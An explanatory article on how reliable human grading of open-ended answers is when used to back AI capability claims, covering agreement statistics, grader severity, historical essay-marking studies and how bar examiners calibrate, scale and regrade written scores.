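# How reliable is human grading of open-ended answers used to announce AI capabilities?

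## What makes a grade reliable?

In human grading of open-ended answers, people read and score free-text responses that no answer key can settle, such as essays, legal analyses, medical advice, mathematical proofs and business reports. Schools and licensing bodies have depended on it for well over a century. AI developers depend on it too, because much of what they want to show about their models can't be tested with multiple-choice questions. Graders usually follow a rubric, a set of written rules for what earns credit and how much. Their scores then become the basis for a headline claim, a public statement of what a model can do, usually given as a single number.

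Such claims come in four common forms. For an exam score, a developer gives a model a test written for people, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 and the US bar exam. Lawyers or researchers grade the essays, and the result is a scaled score (a raw score converted to be comparable across versions of an exam) or a percentile among human candidates. For a medal, mathematicians grade a model's proofs for the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, and give a total score out of 42. Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a model from the Chinese company RedNote scored the full 42 points, compared with 35 for the models of Google DeepMind and OpenAI a year earlier.

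For a rubric pass rate, experts such as physicians list what a good answer must contain. A person or a model grader (a language model that scores answers) then checks each answer against the list, and the pass rate is the share of the available credit that the tested model earned. For a win rate against people, as in OpenAI's GDPval, professionals compare a model's work with a human's work on the same task. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons that the model wins, sometimes with ties added.

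### Reliability, validity and two kinds of error

Grading is reliable to the extent that other graders, or the same graders on another day, would give the same scores. It is valid to the extent that the scores measure what the claim says they measure. If two physicians both give more credit to longer answers, whatever their content, they will agree closely and their grading will be reliable, but their scores will partly measure length. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) lists a preference for longer answers among the known biases of model graders.

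Poor reliability still limits validity. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives the classical definition of reliability as the squared correlation between observed scores and the "true" scores behind them. A reliability of 0.64 therefore means that observed scores correlate at 0.80 with true ones. In this technical sense, a true score is roughly the average that endless repeat gradings would produce, so a mistake that every grader makes is part of the true score and does not lower the reliability.

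Disagreement between graders has two components, and they do very different things to a headline claim. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, write each score as a sum:

$$x_{ij} = \mu + r_i + c_j + v_{ij}$$

In grading, $x_{ij}$ is the score that grader $j$ gives answer $i$, $\mu$ is the overall average, and $r_i$ is how far answer $i$ really lies above or below that average. The term $c_j$ is the grader's severity, a steady tendency to score higher or lower than others (a harsh grader has a negative $c_j$). The term $v_{ij}$ covers everything else, such as a lapse of attention, a liking for one particular argument, or fatigue on a particular afternoon.

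A grader's random errors are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so they tend to cancel. If they are typically about one point, they shift the average of 100 answers by about a tenth of a point. But a grader who is consistently half a point harsh lowers the average by half a point, whether there are 100 answers or 10,000. Adding more graders reduces this effect only if some are harsh and others lenient.

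### Counting agreements

Most published evidence about graders comes as an agreement statistic, such as percent agreement, which is the share of answers that get the same verdict from both graders. Suppose two graders each pass or fail the same 100 answers. Both pass 70, both fail 10, and they disagree on the other 20. Their percent agreement is 80%.

That sounds respectable, but both graders pass most of what they read, and two people who pass most things will often coincide by luck. Suppose the 20 splits fall evenly, ten in each direction. Each grader then passes 80 of the 100 answers. Had each of them handed out those passes at random, both would have passed 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the answers and both would have failed 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Chance agreement is therefore 68%. Kappa is agreement after subtracting the agreement expected by chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level:

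$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.375$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The two graders' agreement is a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

The same 80% agreement can produce very different kappas. Suppose two graders disagree on 20 of 100 answers, each passing ten that the other fails. If they both pass 40 of the remaining answers and both fail the other 40, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.60. If they both pass all 80, chance agreement is 82% and kappa drops to −0.11. Kappa therefore depends on how mixed the answers are as well as on the graders, and Vanbelle and colleagues warn that it can be near zero at 85% agreement when the cases are all very similar. This matters for AI because a strong model may produce answers that nearly all deserve to pass. A low kappa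 on those answers could mean that the graders were careless or that there were few real differences for them to detect.

Published figures for model graders show how much percent agreement and kappa can differ. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of model graders in medicine, gives agreement with human experts of 66% to 96% across 13 studies. One study in the review had 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59, which implies chance agreement of about 51%, much lower than in the example above. The gap is larger in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a comparison of 21 model graders. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended chat questions, 85% agreement with the reference verdicts corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Those two figures imply chance agreement of about 71%, which is possible only if one verdict is far more common than the others. This contradicts the paper's explanation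 that the gap comes from evenly balanced verdicts.

Kappa also doesn't show whether one grader passes more answers than the other, which is a more serious gap for headline claims. If all 20 splits in the 100-answer example fall the same way, the model's pass rate is 90% with the first grader and 70% with the second. Percent agreement is still 80%, but chance agreement is now 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%, so kappa rises slightly, to 0.41. It rises because the usual version, Cohen's kappa, calculates chance agreement from each grader's own pass rate. Scott's version uses the average of the two pass rates and stays at 0.375.

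Splits that fall evenly in both directions suggest random disagreement, while splits that all fall one way suggest that one grader is more severe. Real data will usually show a mix of the two, as does an invented example that Vanbelle and colleagues analyse, in which five obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart-rate traces as normal or abnormal. Pairs of obstetricians agree on 73% of traces on average, with a kappa of 0.45. Without obstetrician E, who calls 12 traces abnormal while the others call between six and nine, agreement rises to 88% and kappa to 0.75. Vanbelle and colleagues attribute the low agreement to how often E chooses "abnormal".

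A difference in severity explains only part of the disagreement. E called 12 traces abnormal and obstetrician C called nine, yet they disagreed on 11. E alone must have called seven of those abnormal, and C alone the other four. Severity explains the surplus of three, but not the eight disagreements that offset each other in the totals. Recalibrating E to call fewer traces abnormal would not have fixed the problem.

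All of these statistics are estimates, and they are often imprecise. With five obstetricians and 20 traces, the 95% confidence interval around the kappa of 0.45 runs from 0.22 to 0.67. Vanbelle and colleagues calculate that estimating an agreement of about 80% to within five percentage points requires 144 cases with three observers, or 95 with eight, assuming about 35% of cases are abnormal. A developer who has two experts grade the same 20 answers therefore learns rather little about how well they agree.

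### Scores on a scale

Many graders give points instead of a pass or a fail, and plain kappa then has an obvious defect: a 5 against a 4 counts as a disagreement just as much as a 5 against a 1. Weighted kappa repairs this by giving large gaps more weight than small ones, as *Factors contributing to visual intrapartum cardiotocograph interpretation variation among healthcare professionals* explains. In the common quadratic version, the weight is the square of the gap:

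$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared gap between the two graders}}{\text{average squared gap expected by chance}}$$

The analyst must choose the weights, and two reasonable choices can give different values for the same scores. Quadratic weights also make a one-point gap look minor, even when it occurs on every answer.

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a rising straight line, regardless of where the line starts or how steep it is. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, object to using it to compare graders because it reflects relative ranking but not whether one grader scores higher overall.

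The intraclass correlation is an attempt to do better. It is the share of all the variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the answers. In the notation of Liljequist and colleagues, with $\sigma_r^2$ for the variance of the answers' quality, $\sigma_c^2$ for the variance of the graders' severity and $\sigma_v^2$ for the leftover noise, it has two main versions:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_v^2} \qquad \text{absolute agreement} = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_c^2 + \sigma_v^2}$$

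The consistency version of the intraclass correlation ignores differences in how harshly graders mark, while the absolute-agreement version counts them as error. If the two values are nearly equal, the graders are about equally harsh, and if consistency is clearly higher, some graders are harsher than others. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both.

A second example shows how much the choice matters. Two graders score 100 answers from 1 to 6. The first gives each score from 2 to 6 to 20 answers. The second scores every answer exactly one point lower, so none of their disagreement is random.

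| Statistic | Value | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0% | How large the gaps are; luck |
| Kappa | −0.19 | How large the gaps are |
| Weighted kappa (quadratic) | 0.80 | That every gap goes the same way |
| Correlation | 1.00 | Any difference in level |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1.00 | Any difference in level |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.80 | How big the gap is in points |

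The first grader's average score is 4.0 and the second's is 3.0. If the passing score is 4, the first grader passes 60% of the answers and the second passes 40%. A developer could truthfully report a perfect correlation between its graders and publish either pass rate.

Even the absolute-agreement figure of 0.80 can understate how much the graders disagree. Liljequist and colleagues note that values above 0.8 or 0.9 are often considered good or excellent, but that what is good enough depends on the use. The figure is as high as 0.80 because the answers vary widely, with a variance of 2 compared with a severity variance of 0.5. If the first grader gave only 4s and 5s, half of each, and the second still graded exactly one point lower, the intraclass correlation would fall to 0.33, although neither grader had changed. A good figure from a mixed pool of human candidates therefore can't be assumed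 to hold for answers from one model, which are likely to be more alike.

It also matters whether a published reliability figure describes one grader or the average of a panel, because averaging smooths out individual quirks and always makes the figure look better. Li and colleagues had twelve graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items on three scales (0–5, 0–10 and 0–100). Each panel's average scores were highly reliable on every scale, but agreement between the students' average and the models' average was lower. That agreement was best on the 0–5 scale and worst on 0–10. So a panel's average can be highly reliable even though another equally reliable panel would have given different scores.

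A low agreement score is ambiguous too, because it doesn't show whether graders are erratic or consistently differ in severity. In a simulation by Dubois and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, human and model graders disagreed so much that Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle any number of graders, was below zero. When the researchers subtracted each grader's average tendency and recalculated alpha, agreement rose substantially, so most of the disagreement came from differences in severity. Those differences are easier to fix than erratic grading, provided someone checks for them.

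### Ranking many candidates and measuring one

Researchers developed statistics that overlook severity largely because severity often does little harm for the purposes they had in mind. An exam usually has to rank many candidates. If one grader reads every essay and is half a point harsh, every candidate loses half a point and the order stays the same. In the notation above, the difference between two candidates with the same grader is $(r_1 + c) - (r_2 + c) = r_1 - r_2$, so the severity cancels out.

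According to *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, researchers who want only the most and least attractive faces in a set need graders to agree on the order, even if some graders give higher scores overall than others. Researchers who want the faces above a fixed score also need graders to use the same levels. The study cautions that Cronbach's alpha, one of the most widely used reliability statistics, measures only consistency.

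Headline claims are nearly always fixed-score claims, which report the level of a single candidate, the model. With no second score to subtract, all of $c$ stays in the reported score. Graders can be excellent by the standards of exam research, with correlations above 0.9, and still give a model a score well above or below what another equally good panel would have given.

The effect of a grader's severity depends on the form of the claim. A rubric pass rate is the most exposed, because the test may include no human answers for comparison and the full effect of a strict reading shows up in the rate. An exam score comes with a human comparison, but the human candidates' essays were usually graded by other people at another time. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that the same person's severity can also drift, so even rehiring the original graders would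 not guarantee the original standard.

Medals go to the top half of the human contestants, with gold for roughly the top 8% (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). Because medals depend on rank, if the official graders are harsh one year, the score needed for gold drops along with everyone's total. A model benefits from this adjustment only if its proofs are graded the same way. In 2025 the IMO graded Google DeepMind's proofs, while OpenAI relied on three outside medallists to grade its own model's proofs, according to *Google Gemini, OpenAI Gold Medal in Math Olympiad, Advancing AI*. Any difference in severity between those three people and the official graders affected OpenAI's total. It is also hard to compare 35 points in 2025 with 42 in 2026 because the problems were different.

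In a win rate, the same professional reads both pieces of work, so general harshness cancels out, as it does in a ranking. For the same reason, a finding that one model beat another under the same graders is usually more reliable than either model's score. Bias for or against machines does not cancel out, so the win rate will shift if graders can tell which piece came from a machine and think better or worse of it for that reason.

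Psychometricians do have a way to estimate severity and correct for it. The many-facet Rasch model, in the form that *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives, treats each score as the outcome of four quantities:

$$\ln \frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}} = a - d - s - t_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability that the grader gives the answer a score of $k$, so the left side is the log of the odds of that score over the next one down. The right side contains the candidate's ability $a$, the question's difficulty $d$, the grader's severity $s$ and the difficulty of the step up to score $k$, $t_k$. All four are on the same scale, so an analyst can see how much a harsh grader lowers a candidate's scores. If a candidate has an even chance of getting the higher of two adjacent scores, a grader who is one unit more severe cuts that chance to about 27%.

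*Rating the Raters* (2026) applies this method to ratings of hate speech in comments, estimating a separate severity for each grader. Language testers often pair it with generalizability theory, which splits the variation in scores into shares due to graders, questions and other sources. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains that testers use generalizability theory to decide how many graders and questions a test needs, and the Rasch model to find individual graders whose scoring is unusual.

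But the scores alone can't separate the candidates' ability from the severity of the panel as a whole. Adding the same amount to every candidate's ability and every grader's severity leaves the right side of the equation unchanged, so a brilliant model graded by a harsh panel can get the same scores as a mediocre one graded by a lenient panel. Analysts fix the average severity at zero, which works well for comparing graders with each other but doesn't show whether the whole panel is harsh. To find that out, the same graders would have to score the model's answers mixed with others whose level is already known, such as scripts from past human candidates.

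## How closely do examiners agree on students' essays?

In 1912 Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott sent the same two English papers to 200 high schools and asked teachers to score them out of 100. *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English* (Brimi, 2011) reports that they received 142 usable replies. The median scores were about 87 for the first paper and 79 for the second, but scores for a single paper varied by as much as 35 or 40 points, which Starch and Elliott called "almost shocking". Twenty-two teachers failed the second paper, which the student's own teacher had passed. *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability* (Meadows and Billington, 2005) gives an even wider range for one paper, from 50 to 98.

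Ranges like these exaggerate the usual disagreement, because they depend on the two most extreme teachers and tend to grow as more teachers take part. If the scores were roughly bell-shaped, ranges of 35 to 48 points among 142 people would imply a standard deviation of about 7 to 9 points. Two teachers picked at random would then differ by about 8 to 10 points on average, which is still enough to decide whether a student passes.

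Different pass marks don't explain the spread. Some schools required 70 and others 75, but the median scores in the two groups were similar. Starch and Elliott expected teachers to agree more closely on mathematics, but when they repeated the experiment with a geometry paper in 1913, the scores varied even more. They suspected that some teachers had taken off points for untidy work while others ignored it. *What We Know About Grading*, a summary of this early research, describes another 1913 study in which Starch separated the causes of disagreement. Differences in teachers' general standards had some influence, but the weight each teacher gave to things like content and form had more, as did teachers' inability to tell apart papers of nearly equal merit.

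Starch and Elliott's teachers had no shared criteria. Brimi repeated the experiment with 90 teachers from one American school district, all trained in the same scheme for assessing writing. He asked each teacher to build a 100-point rubric from the scheme's traits, which include ideas, organization and word choice, and then to score one student's research paper. The 73 who scored it out of 100 gave scores ranging from 50 to 96. The teachers chose their own weights for the traits, so this isn't quite a fair test of training. The student also argued that abortion should be illegal, and Brimi acknowledges that graders' own views may have widened the range.

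### Why readers differ

In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) had 53 readers sort 300 papers by college freshmen into nine grades to find out what the readers disagreed about. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives, and they worked without a common rubric. Every paper got at least five different grades, and 94% got at least seven. The median correlation between two readers' grades was 0.31.

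More than half of the variation in grades was either random or due to preferences peculiar to one reader. The rest reflected a substantial core of agreement about general merit, along with five "schools of thought". Diederich and colleagues identified these schools with factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of readers whose grades rise and fall together. The readers don't seem to have divided mainly by profession, because those in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another. The exact number of schools may not mean much. In an earlier study of 20 readers and 38 essays, *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, Torgerson and Green (1950) found only three, and thought even those could be due to chance.

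Individual readers can agree this poorly and still produce a dependable average. If 0.31 is typical of all the pairs of readers, the mean grade of all 53 has a reliability of about 0.96 by the standard formula for averaging, so another 53 readers from the same professions would put the papers in nearly the same order. The mean grade of two readers would have a reliability of about 0.47.

### Trained graders in large exams

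Exam boards do much more than Diederich did to keep grading consistent. In England they provide detailed rubrics and check graders' work during grading, which produces a lot of data. Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira analysed 16.4 million scoring decisions in *Marking consistency metrics*, a report for the exams regulator Ofqual. The decisions came mostly from a procedure called seeding, in which senior examiners choose some real answers and decide on a "definitive" mark for each. The board then mixes these answers into graders' ordinary work without telling them which ones they are. The seeded answers typically make up about 5% of what graders read.

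Rhead and colleagues used the gaps between the graders' scores and the definitive marks to estimate the probability that a candidate's final grade matches the one the definitive marks would have given. It ranged from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for a combined English language and literature qualification. The probability that the two grades differ by at most one was above 0.95 for every qualification.

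The more essay subjects a student takes, the more likely it is that at least one grade will differ from the definitive grade. HEPI's *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?* uses Ofqual's figures to calculate that about 81 of every 100 students taking mathematics, further mathematics and physics at A level (the exams at 18) get the definitive grade in all three. For English language, English literature and history, the figure is about 20. A grade that differs from the definitive one isn't necessarily wrong, though. Rhead and colleagues point out that some answers could legitimately earn more than one mark, and the boards' systems record only one.

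The chance of getting the definitive grade also depends on how far apart the grade boundaries are. If grading error has a standard deviation of four points, a candidate in the middle of a 10-point grade band gets the definitive grade about 79% of the time, compared with about 99% in a 20-point band. A candidate right on a boundary gets it about half the time in either case. Part of the gap between mathematics and English could therefore come from differences in how widely the exams spread candidates out, rather than in how well graders agree.

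Scores on individual questions avoid this complication. Rhead and colleagues reviewed research from other countries on questions worth six marks, including large essay programmes. Graders gave the same score 46% to 75% of the time and came within one point 87% to 98% of the time. Grading in England fell broadly within the same range and stayed stable from 2013 to 2017. Agreement within one point is a generous standard on such a short scale. Meadows and Billington describe a Californian programme in which students failed with a 3 out of 6 and passed with a 4.

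Agreement also looks better when the second grader can see the first one's score. In a 1979 study, experienced graders re-scored exam scripts, and the correlations were around 0.95 with the original marks and comments left on and about 0.85 with them removed. A score checked by a second grader who has seen it is therefore weaker evidence than two independent scores.

Recent data with independent scores show a similar pattern. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) uses 32,534 student answers to mock versions of the GCSE, the exam English students take at about 16. Two qualified examiners scored each answer separately. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.84 in mathematics, 0.69 in the sciences and 0.65 in English. The English figure comes from only 899 answers to eight questions, so the small gap between English and science may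 not be real. The gap between mathematics and the other subjects is much larger.

Even in mathematics, agreement varies from question to question. In *Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments*, Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues (2026) had pairs of experienced graders score 30 university students' answers to each of six questions. When grading by hand, the pairs reached weighted kappas from 0.70 to 0.96, and their scores differed by a median of one point. With only 30 answers per question, chance probably accounts for some of that spread.

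### What pulls graders apart

Some graders are harsher than others, and training does little to change this. Meadows and Billington describe a ten-year study in which most graders kept their own level of leniency despite retraining before every session. Eckes found that trained graders of TestDaF, a German language test, also differed strongly in severity. They were fairly consistent overall but much less so across criteria. A grader might be strict about one aspect of writing and relaxed about another, so a single correction for each grader's severity would not account for these differences.

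Such corrections also assume that a grader's severity stays constant. Congdon and McQueen tracked 16 graders over seven days, and ten of them were significantly more or less severe on the last day than on the first. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, measured severity over five successive periods and found that graders drifted towards the mean. Feedback can also cause drift. Some graders whom supervisors had judged too lenient early on were too severe later, perhaps because they had overcompensated.

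Two studies of English exam boards, however, found little or no change in examiners' severity over a grading period. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that drift between test sittings changed students' scores by less than one point, on scales spanning 432 to 582 points. Measurement Inc. is itself a scoring company, but the result is plausible for a long test that many people grade, because individual graders' shifts can offset one another. Shifts are much less likely to offset one another on a panel of three experts.

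An essay's score also depends on which essays the grader has just read. In a 1975 experiment, student teachers gave two average essays significantly lower scores after reading five good essays than after reading five poor ones. Later researchers tried to remove this contrast effect by warning graders about it, asking them to sort the essays into rough categories before scoring, and giving them model essays for comparison, but none of these methods worked. The effect may fade once a grader has read enough essays to settle on a standard, but the evidence on that is mixed. Shuffling the essays separately for each grader doesn't stop the effect, but it keeps the same essay from always following a very good one.

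Many graders also avoid the ends of the scale, a habit that Eckes and Jin (2021) call central tendency. Suppose a grader pulls every score on a 0–10 scale a third of the way towards the midpoint. An answer that deserves 9 gets about 7.7, and one that deserves 1 gets about 2.3. The average for a mixed group of students hardly changes, and the grader's scores can still correlate perfectly with an unbiased colleague's. But a candidate whose answers all deserve 9 averages only about 7.7.

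Forcing graders to use the whole scale is one remedy. In 1915 Starch had teachers sort papers into five categories in fixed proportions, and the average variability of their grades fell from 4.2 points to 2.8. This method only makes sense for a group of candidates of mixed ability. It can't show how good a single candidate is, because the proportions fix the average in advance.

The halo effect occurs when one good quality, such as neat handwriting, raises an answer's scores on other qualities. In a 1976 experiment with 45 teachers and 36 student teachers, papers in better handwriting got higher scores regardless of their content. Experience does seem to reduce this bias. Studies of professional examiners in English literature and chemistry did not find it, and Meadows and Billington suggest that well-defined rubrics and good training meetings may be why. Graders may find subtler qualities,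 such as an elegant style, harder to ignore than handwriting. When the halo effect occurs, separate scores for accuracy, clarity and completeness are less independent than they appear.

Training is most useful for making individual graders consistent with themselves and for bringing newcomers whose scoring is unusual into closer agreement with the rest. Working together also helps. In a 1988 comparison, graders who met in person under supervision reached a reliability of 0.75, while those who worked at home from written instructions averaged 0.62. But trained graders can still disagree widely. In a 1962 study, 19 graders scored the same English script ten days after a briefing, and their scores ranged from 24% to 54%. Baird, Greatorex and Bell found that graders who skipped the usual discussion of the rubric were as reliable as those who attended, possibly because they had years of practice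 on similar exams.

### From short answers to long arguments

How closely graders agree depends heavily on the type of question. The table lists correlations between graders reported in studies that Meadows and Billington review, plus the figure from Diederich and colleagues.

| Work graded | Correlation between graders |
|---|---|
| University mathematics, 1930s | 0.96 on average |
| Physics exam, 1974 | 0.94 on average |
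| English compositions, West Africa, 1972 | 0.51 to 0.76 |
| University history, 1930s | 0.44 on average |
| College essays without a rubric, 1961 | 0.31 (median) |

These studies used different candidates and procedures, so small differences between the rows mean little, but the overall pattern also appears within single exam systems. Ofqual's first study of marking consistency found that graders matched the definitive mark on about 95% of physics questions but only 50% of English ones, according to Schools Week's *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade*. Part of that gap arises because two graders are more likely to match exactly on a question worth one or two points than on an essay worth 40.

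Agreement also depends on how much the grader has to decide. A multiple-choice question leaves nothing to judgement, and a short factual answer leaves little. A rubric can assign points to each step of a long calculation, but an essay can succeed in more ways than any rubric can list. Graders must therefore decide for themselves how much a fresh idea makes up for a weak structure. Graders without a shared rubric can disagree about mathematics too, as Starch and Elliott's geometry paper showed.

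Examiners disagree most about essays in the middle of the range. When 13 student teachers graded 17 essays in 1932, ten of them put the same essay first and seven put the same one last, but their rankings of the essays in between varied widely. Exam boards could avoid most of this disagreement by asking only short questions with definite answers. Newton, who compared English and mathematics grading in 1996, concluded that inconsistency in English is largely inevitable as long as schools value the kinds of writing that English exams ask for.

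## How do bar and medical examiners keep grades consistent?

Licensing examiners decide whether a person may practise, so their graders need to apply the same standard across years and places. In the US, law graduates take the bar exam, and the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) writes the questions that most states use. Many states share one version, the Uniform Bar Examination, which has 200 multiple-choice questions, six 30-minute essays and two 90-minute performance tests, in which candidates draft a legal document from a file of supplied materials. The written work counts for half of the score. Each state, or "jurisdiction", grades its own candidates' writing. NCBE began replacing this exam with one called NextGen in July 2026, but both will be offered until 2028.

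### From draft question to calibrated grader

The lawyers who draft a question also write a detailed discussion of the issues it raises and how a candidate might resolve them. NCBE calls this discussion an "analysis" for essay questions and a "point sheet" for performance tests. Committees revise the question and its grading materials together, and the whole process takes at least two years. Gundersen (2016), who directed test operations at NCBE, notes that writing the grading materials often exposes faults in the question.

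NCBE holds a one-day grading workshop on the weekend after the exam. Attendance is voluntary but high. Graders silently read several real answers from around the country, score them from 1 to 6 and explain their scores, especially if a score is out of line with the rest. NCBE may then refine the grading materials or change how much each part of the question counts, and it releases the final version a day or so later.

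The graders next calibrate their scoring. Gundersen (2015) recommends that everyone grading a question score the same ten or more papers and resolve their differences as a group. They then score another ten to see whether they now agree, and a third ten if necessary. Jurisdictions with hundreds or thousands of papers can also include a few shared ones in each grader's pile to check that the standard hasn't changed. In a column on regrading, Albanese (2016), then NCBE's director of testing and research, gives the example of a standard that requires graders to score each of 30 papers to within one point. If that means within one point of an agreed grade, two graders could both meet the standard while giving the same paper a 3 and a 5.

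### What a 5 means

NCBE trains graders to use relative grading, which means ranking the papers against one another. Graders give a 6 to the best papers in their pile, even if none covers every issue, and a 1 to the weakest, even if they contain some good material. A 5 means that a paper is better than most in the pile but not among the best.

A grade of 5 doesn't correspond to a fixed rank, because NCBE sets no quotas. If a grader spreads 30 papers evenly over the six grades, the papers ranked sixth to tenth get a 5. If another grader gives only two 6s and four 5s, the papers ranked third to sixth get a 5. Both graders are following the advice to use the whole scale.

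The quality of the other answers in the pile matters more. Case (2020), a former NCBE director of testing, reports that bar essays show the same contrast effect as student essays. Average essay grades in February also tend to match those in July, although February's candidates are consistently weaker as a group. The same answer could therefore earn a 4 in July and a 5 in February without any grader making a mistake. An answer from outside the pile, such as one by a language model, has no grade in this system until someone grades it alongside candidates' answers. The study behind GPT-4's bar exam score omitted this step, among others.

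NCBE has practical reasons for ranking essays. With multiple-choice questions, it can repeat some old questions in each new exam and use them to adjust for differences in difficulty, which is called equating. Essay questions are too few and too memorable to reuse. Without ranking, graders would have to hold an absolute standard while both the questions and the candidates changed, which Gundersen considers extremely difficult, if not impossible. Ranking also limits the effect of severity, because even a harsh grader has to give some essays a 6.

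The method works only if graders spread their scores out. If a grader gives three-quarters of the papers a 4, that question barely separates the candidates and contributes almost nothing to the exam. This happens easily. The Bar Examiner, NCBE's magazine, describes a law professor who graded three essays on a scale from 0 to 6 and gave almost only 2s, 3s and 4s. In simulations with real bar exam grades, Albanese (2016) found that as the spread of a question's grades shrank, its correlation with candidates' total written scores fell roughly in proportion. He warns against spreading scores where there is no real difference in quality, but a grader told to use all six grades may see differences that don't exist.

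### How scaling gives the grades a meaning

To turn these rankings into scores that are comparable across sittings, most jurisdictions scale them to the multiple-choice results. They convert each candidate's total written score, $x$, as follows:

$$\text{scaled score} = M + S \times \frac{x - m}{s}$$

Here $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the written scores in that jurisdiction, and $M$ and $S$ are the mean and standard deviation of the same candidates' multiple-choice scores. In Case's example, the written scores average 40 with a standard deviation of 5.2, and the multiple-choice scores average 140 with a standard deviation of 15. A written score of 29 is 2.1 standard deviations below the written mean, so the scaled score is about 108.

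Scaling removes any severity that affects every candidate equally. If harsher graders had taken three more points off every total, this candidate would have 26 and the average would be 37, but the gap would still be 11 points and the scaled score would still be 108. Bar examiners can correct for the harshness of a whole panel even though they couldn't detect it from the graders' scores alone. They can do this only because all the candidates also took a test with a stable scale.

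The correction assumes that a group's multiple-choice results are a good guide to its average level in writing. Albanese (2016) reports correlations between multiple-choice and writing scores that averaged 0.66 across 14 jurisdictions in July 2015 and 0.60 across 17 in February 2016. Allowing for measurement error in both scores raises these averages to roughly 0.8 and 0.7. These correlations support the assumption reasonably well, but a group that wrote unusually well for its multiple-choice level would get no credit for doing so.

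From July 2020, Nevada gave a series of bar exams without the anchor, using only essays and performance tests. According to AccessLex (2023), examiners had to define minimum competence for each question and relied on multiple graders, careful rubrics and calibration training to keep the scores reliable.

### The reliability of the written scores

Albanese also reported that the reliability of candidates' total written scores averaged 0.73 in July 2015 (0.62 to 0.82 across jurisdictions) and 0.72 in February 2016 (0.48 to 0.77). No jurisdiction reached 0.90, the usual minimum for high-stakes tests, while the multiple-choice section typically reaches 0.92. Each half of the exam takes six hours, so testing time doesn't explain the gap.

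These figures measure how consistently candidates perform from one question to the next. Grading error lowers them, and so does chance, when a candidate happens to know the law behind one essay but not another. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, a reliability of 0.73 from eight pieces of writing implies a correlation of about 0.25 between the scores on any two pieces. Reaching a reliability of 0.90 would take about 27 pieces, or 20 hours of writing.

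The uncertainty in an individual candidate's written score is large. If scaled written scores have a standard deviation of 15, a reliability of 0.73 gives a standard error of nearly 8 points, while passing standards in these jurisdictions ranged only from 130 to 140. This is why every jurisdiction using the Uniform Bar Examination bases its decision on the combined score, which is more reliable.

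In the column on regrading, Albanese writes that most graders probably give at least one paper the wrong grade on a first pass, and that some have to read hundreds or even thousands of papers under severe time pressure. Jurisdictions also differ in how many graders read each paper, how many practice papers they use and whether graders calibrate on shared papers at all. Scaling can't correct mistakes in how graders rank papers, because it preserves that ranking.

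### Regrading only the failures

Many jurisdictions have tried to catch mistakes by regrading some papers. In an April 2011 survey, 24 of the 41 jurisdictions that replied did some regrading, and Albanese found that 23 of those 24 regraded only candidates below the pass line. This practice corrects grades that were too low but misses those that were too high.

Suppose 100 candidates have written answers exactly at the pass mark, so random grading error decides who passes. The first grading passes about 50. If examiners regrade only the 50 who failed and replace their old grades, about 25 of them pass, raising the total to 75. If examiners regraded everyone, about 25 would move up and 25 down, leaving the total at 50. In general, when only failing candidates are regraded, a candidate with a probability $p$ of passing any one grading has a probability of $1-(1-p)^2$ of passing overall. A 20%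 chance therefore becomes 36%. If examiners average the two grades for those who failed instead of replacing the first, about 62 or 63 of the 100 borderline candidates pass.

Two other things can bias the second grading. Graders know the papers failed and may feel sympathy, or the opposite. With no good answers in the pile, the less bad ones also look better. Albanese recommends mixing in papers with the full range of grades and regrading equal numbers from just above and just below the line. NCBE thinks it is better still to put all the effort into the first grading. Colorado had already done this, dropping regrading in February 2013 so that graders would score every answer while they were focused and calibrated, according to the Colorado Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel's *Holistic Grading*.

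An AI developer that asks for a second opinion only on answers marked wrong will raise its model's score in the same way, even if every grader is honest.

### Two graders for every answer

NextGen drops relative grading. Light, Reshetar and Shoemaker (2024) describe a rubric for each question that defines what an answer must show to earn each score, with annotated sample answers. A score therefore doesn't depend on how other candidates did, and graders could in principle apply the rubric to a machine's answer too. Grader severity becomes a bigger worry, because graders no longer have to give both high and low scores. To keep the standard steady, NCBE uses seeding, as English exam boards do, and alerts graders who drift from the agreed scores.

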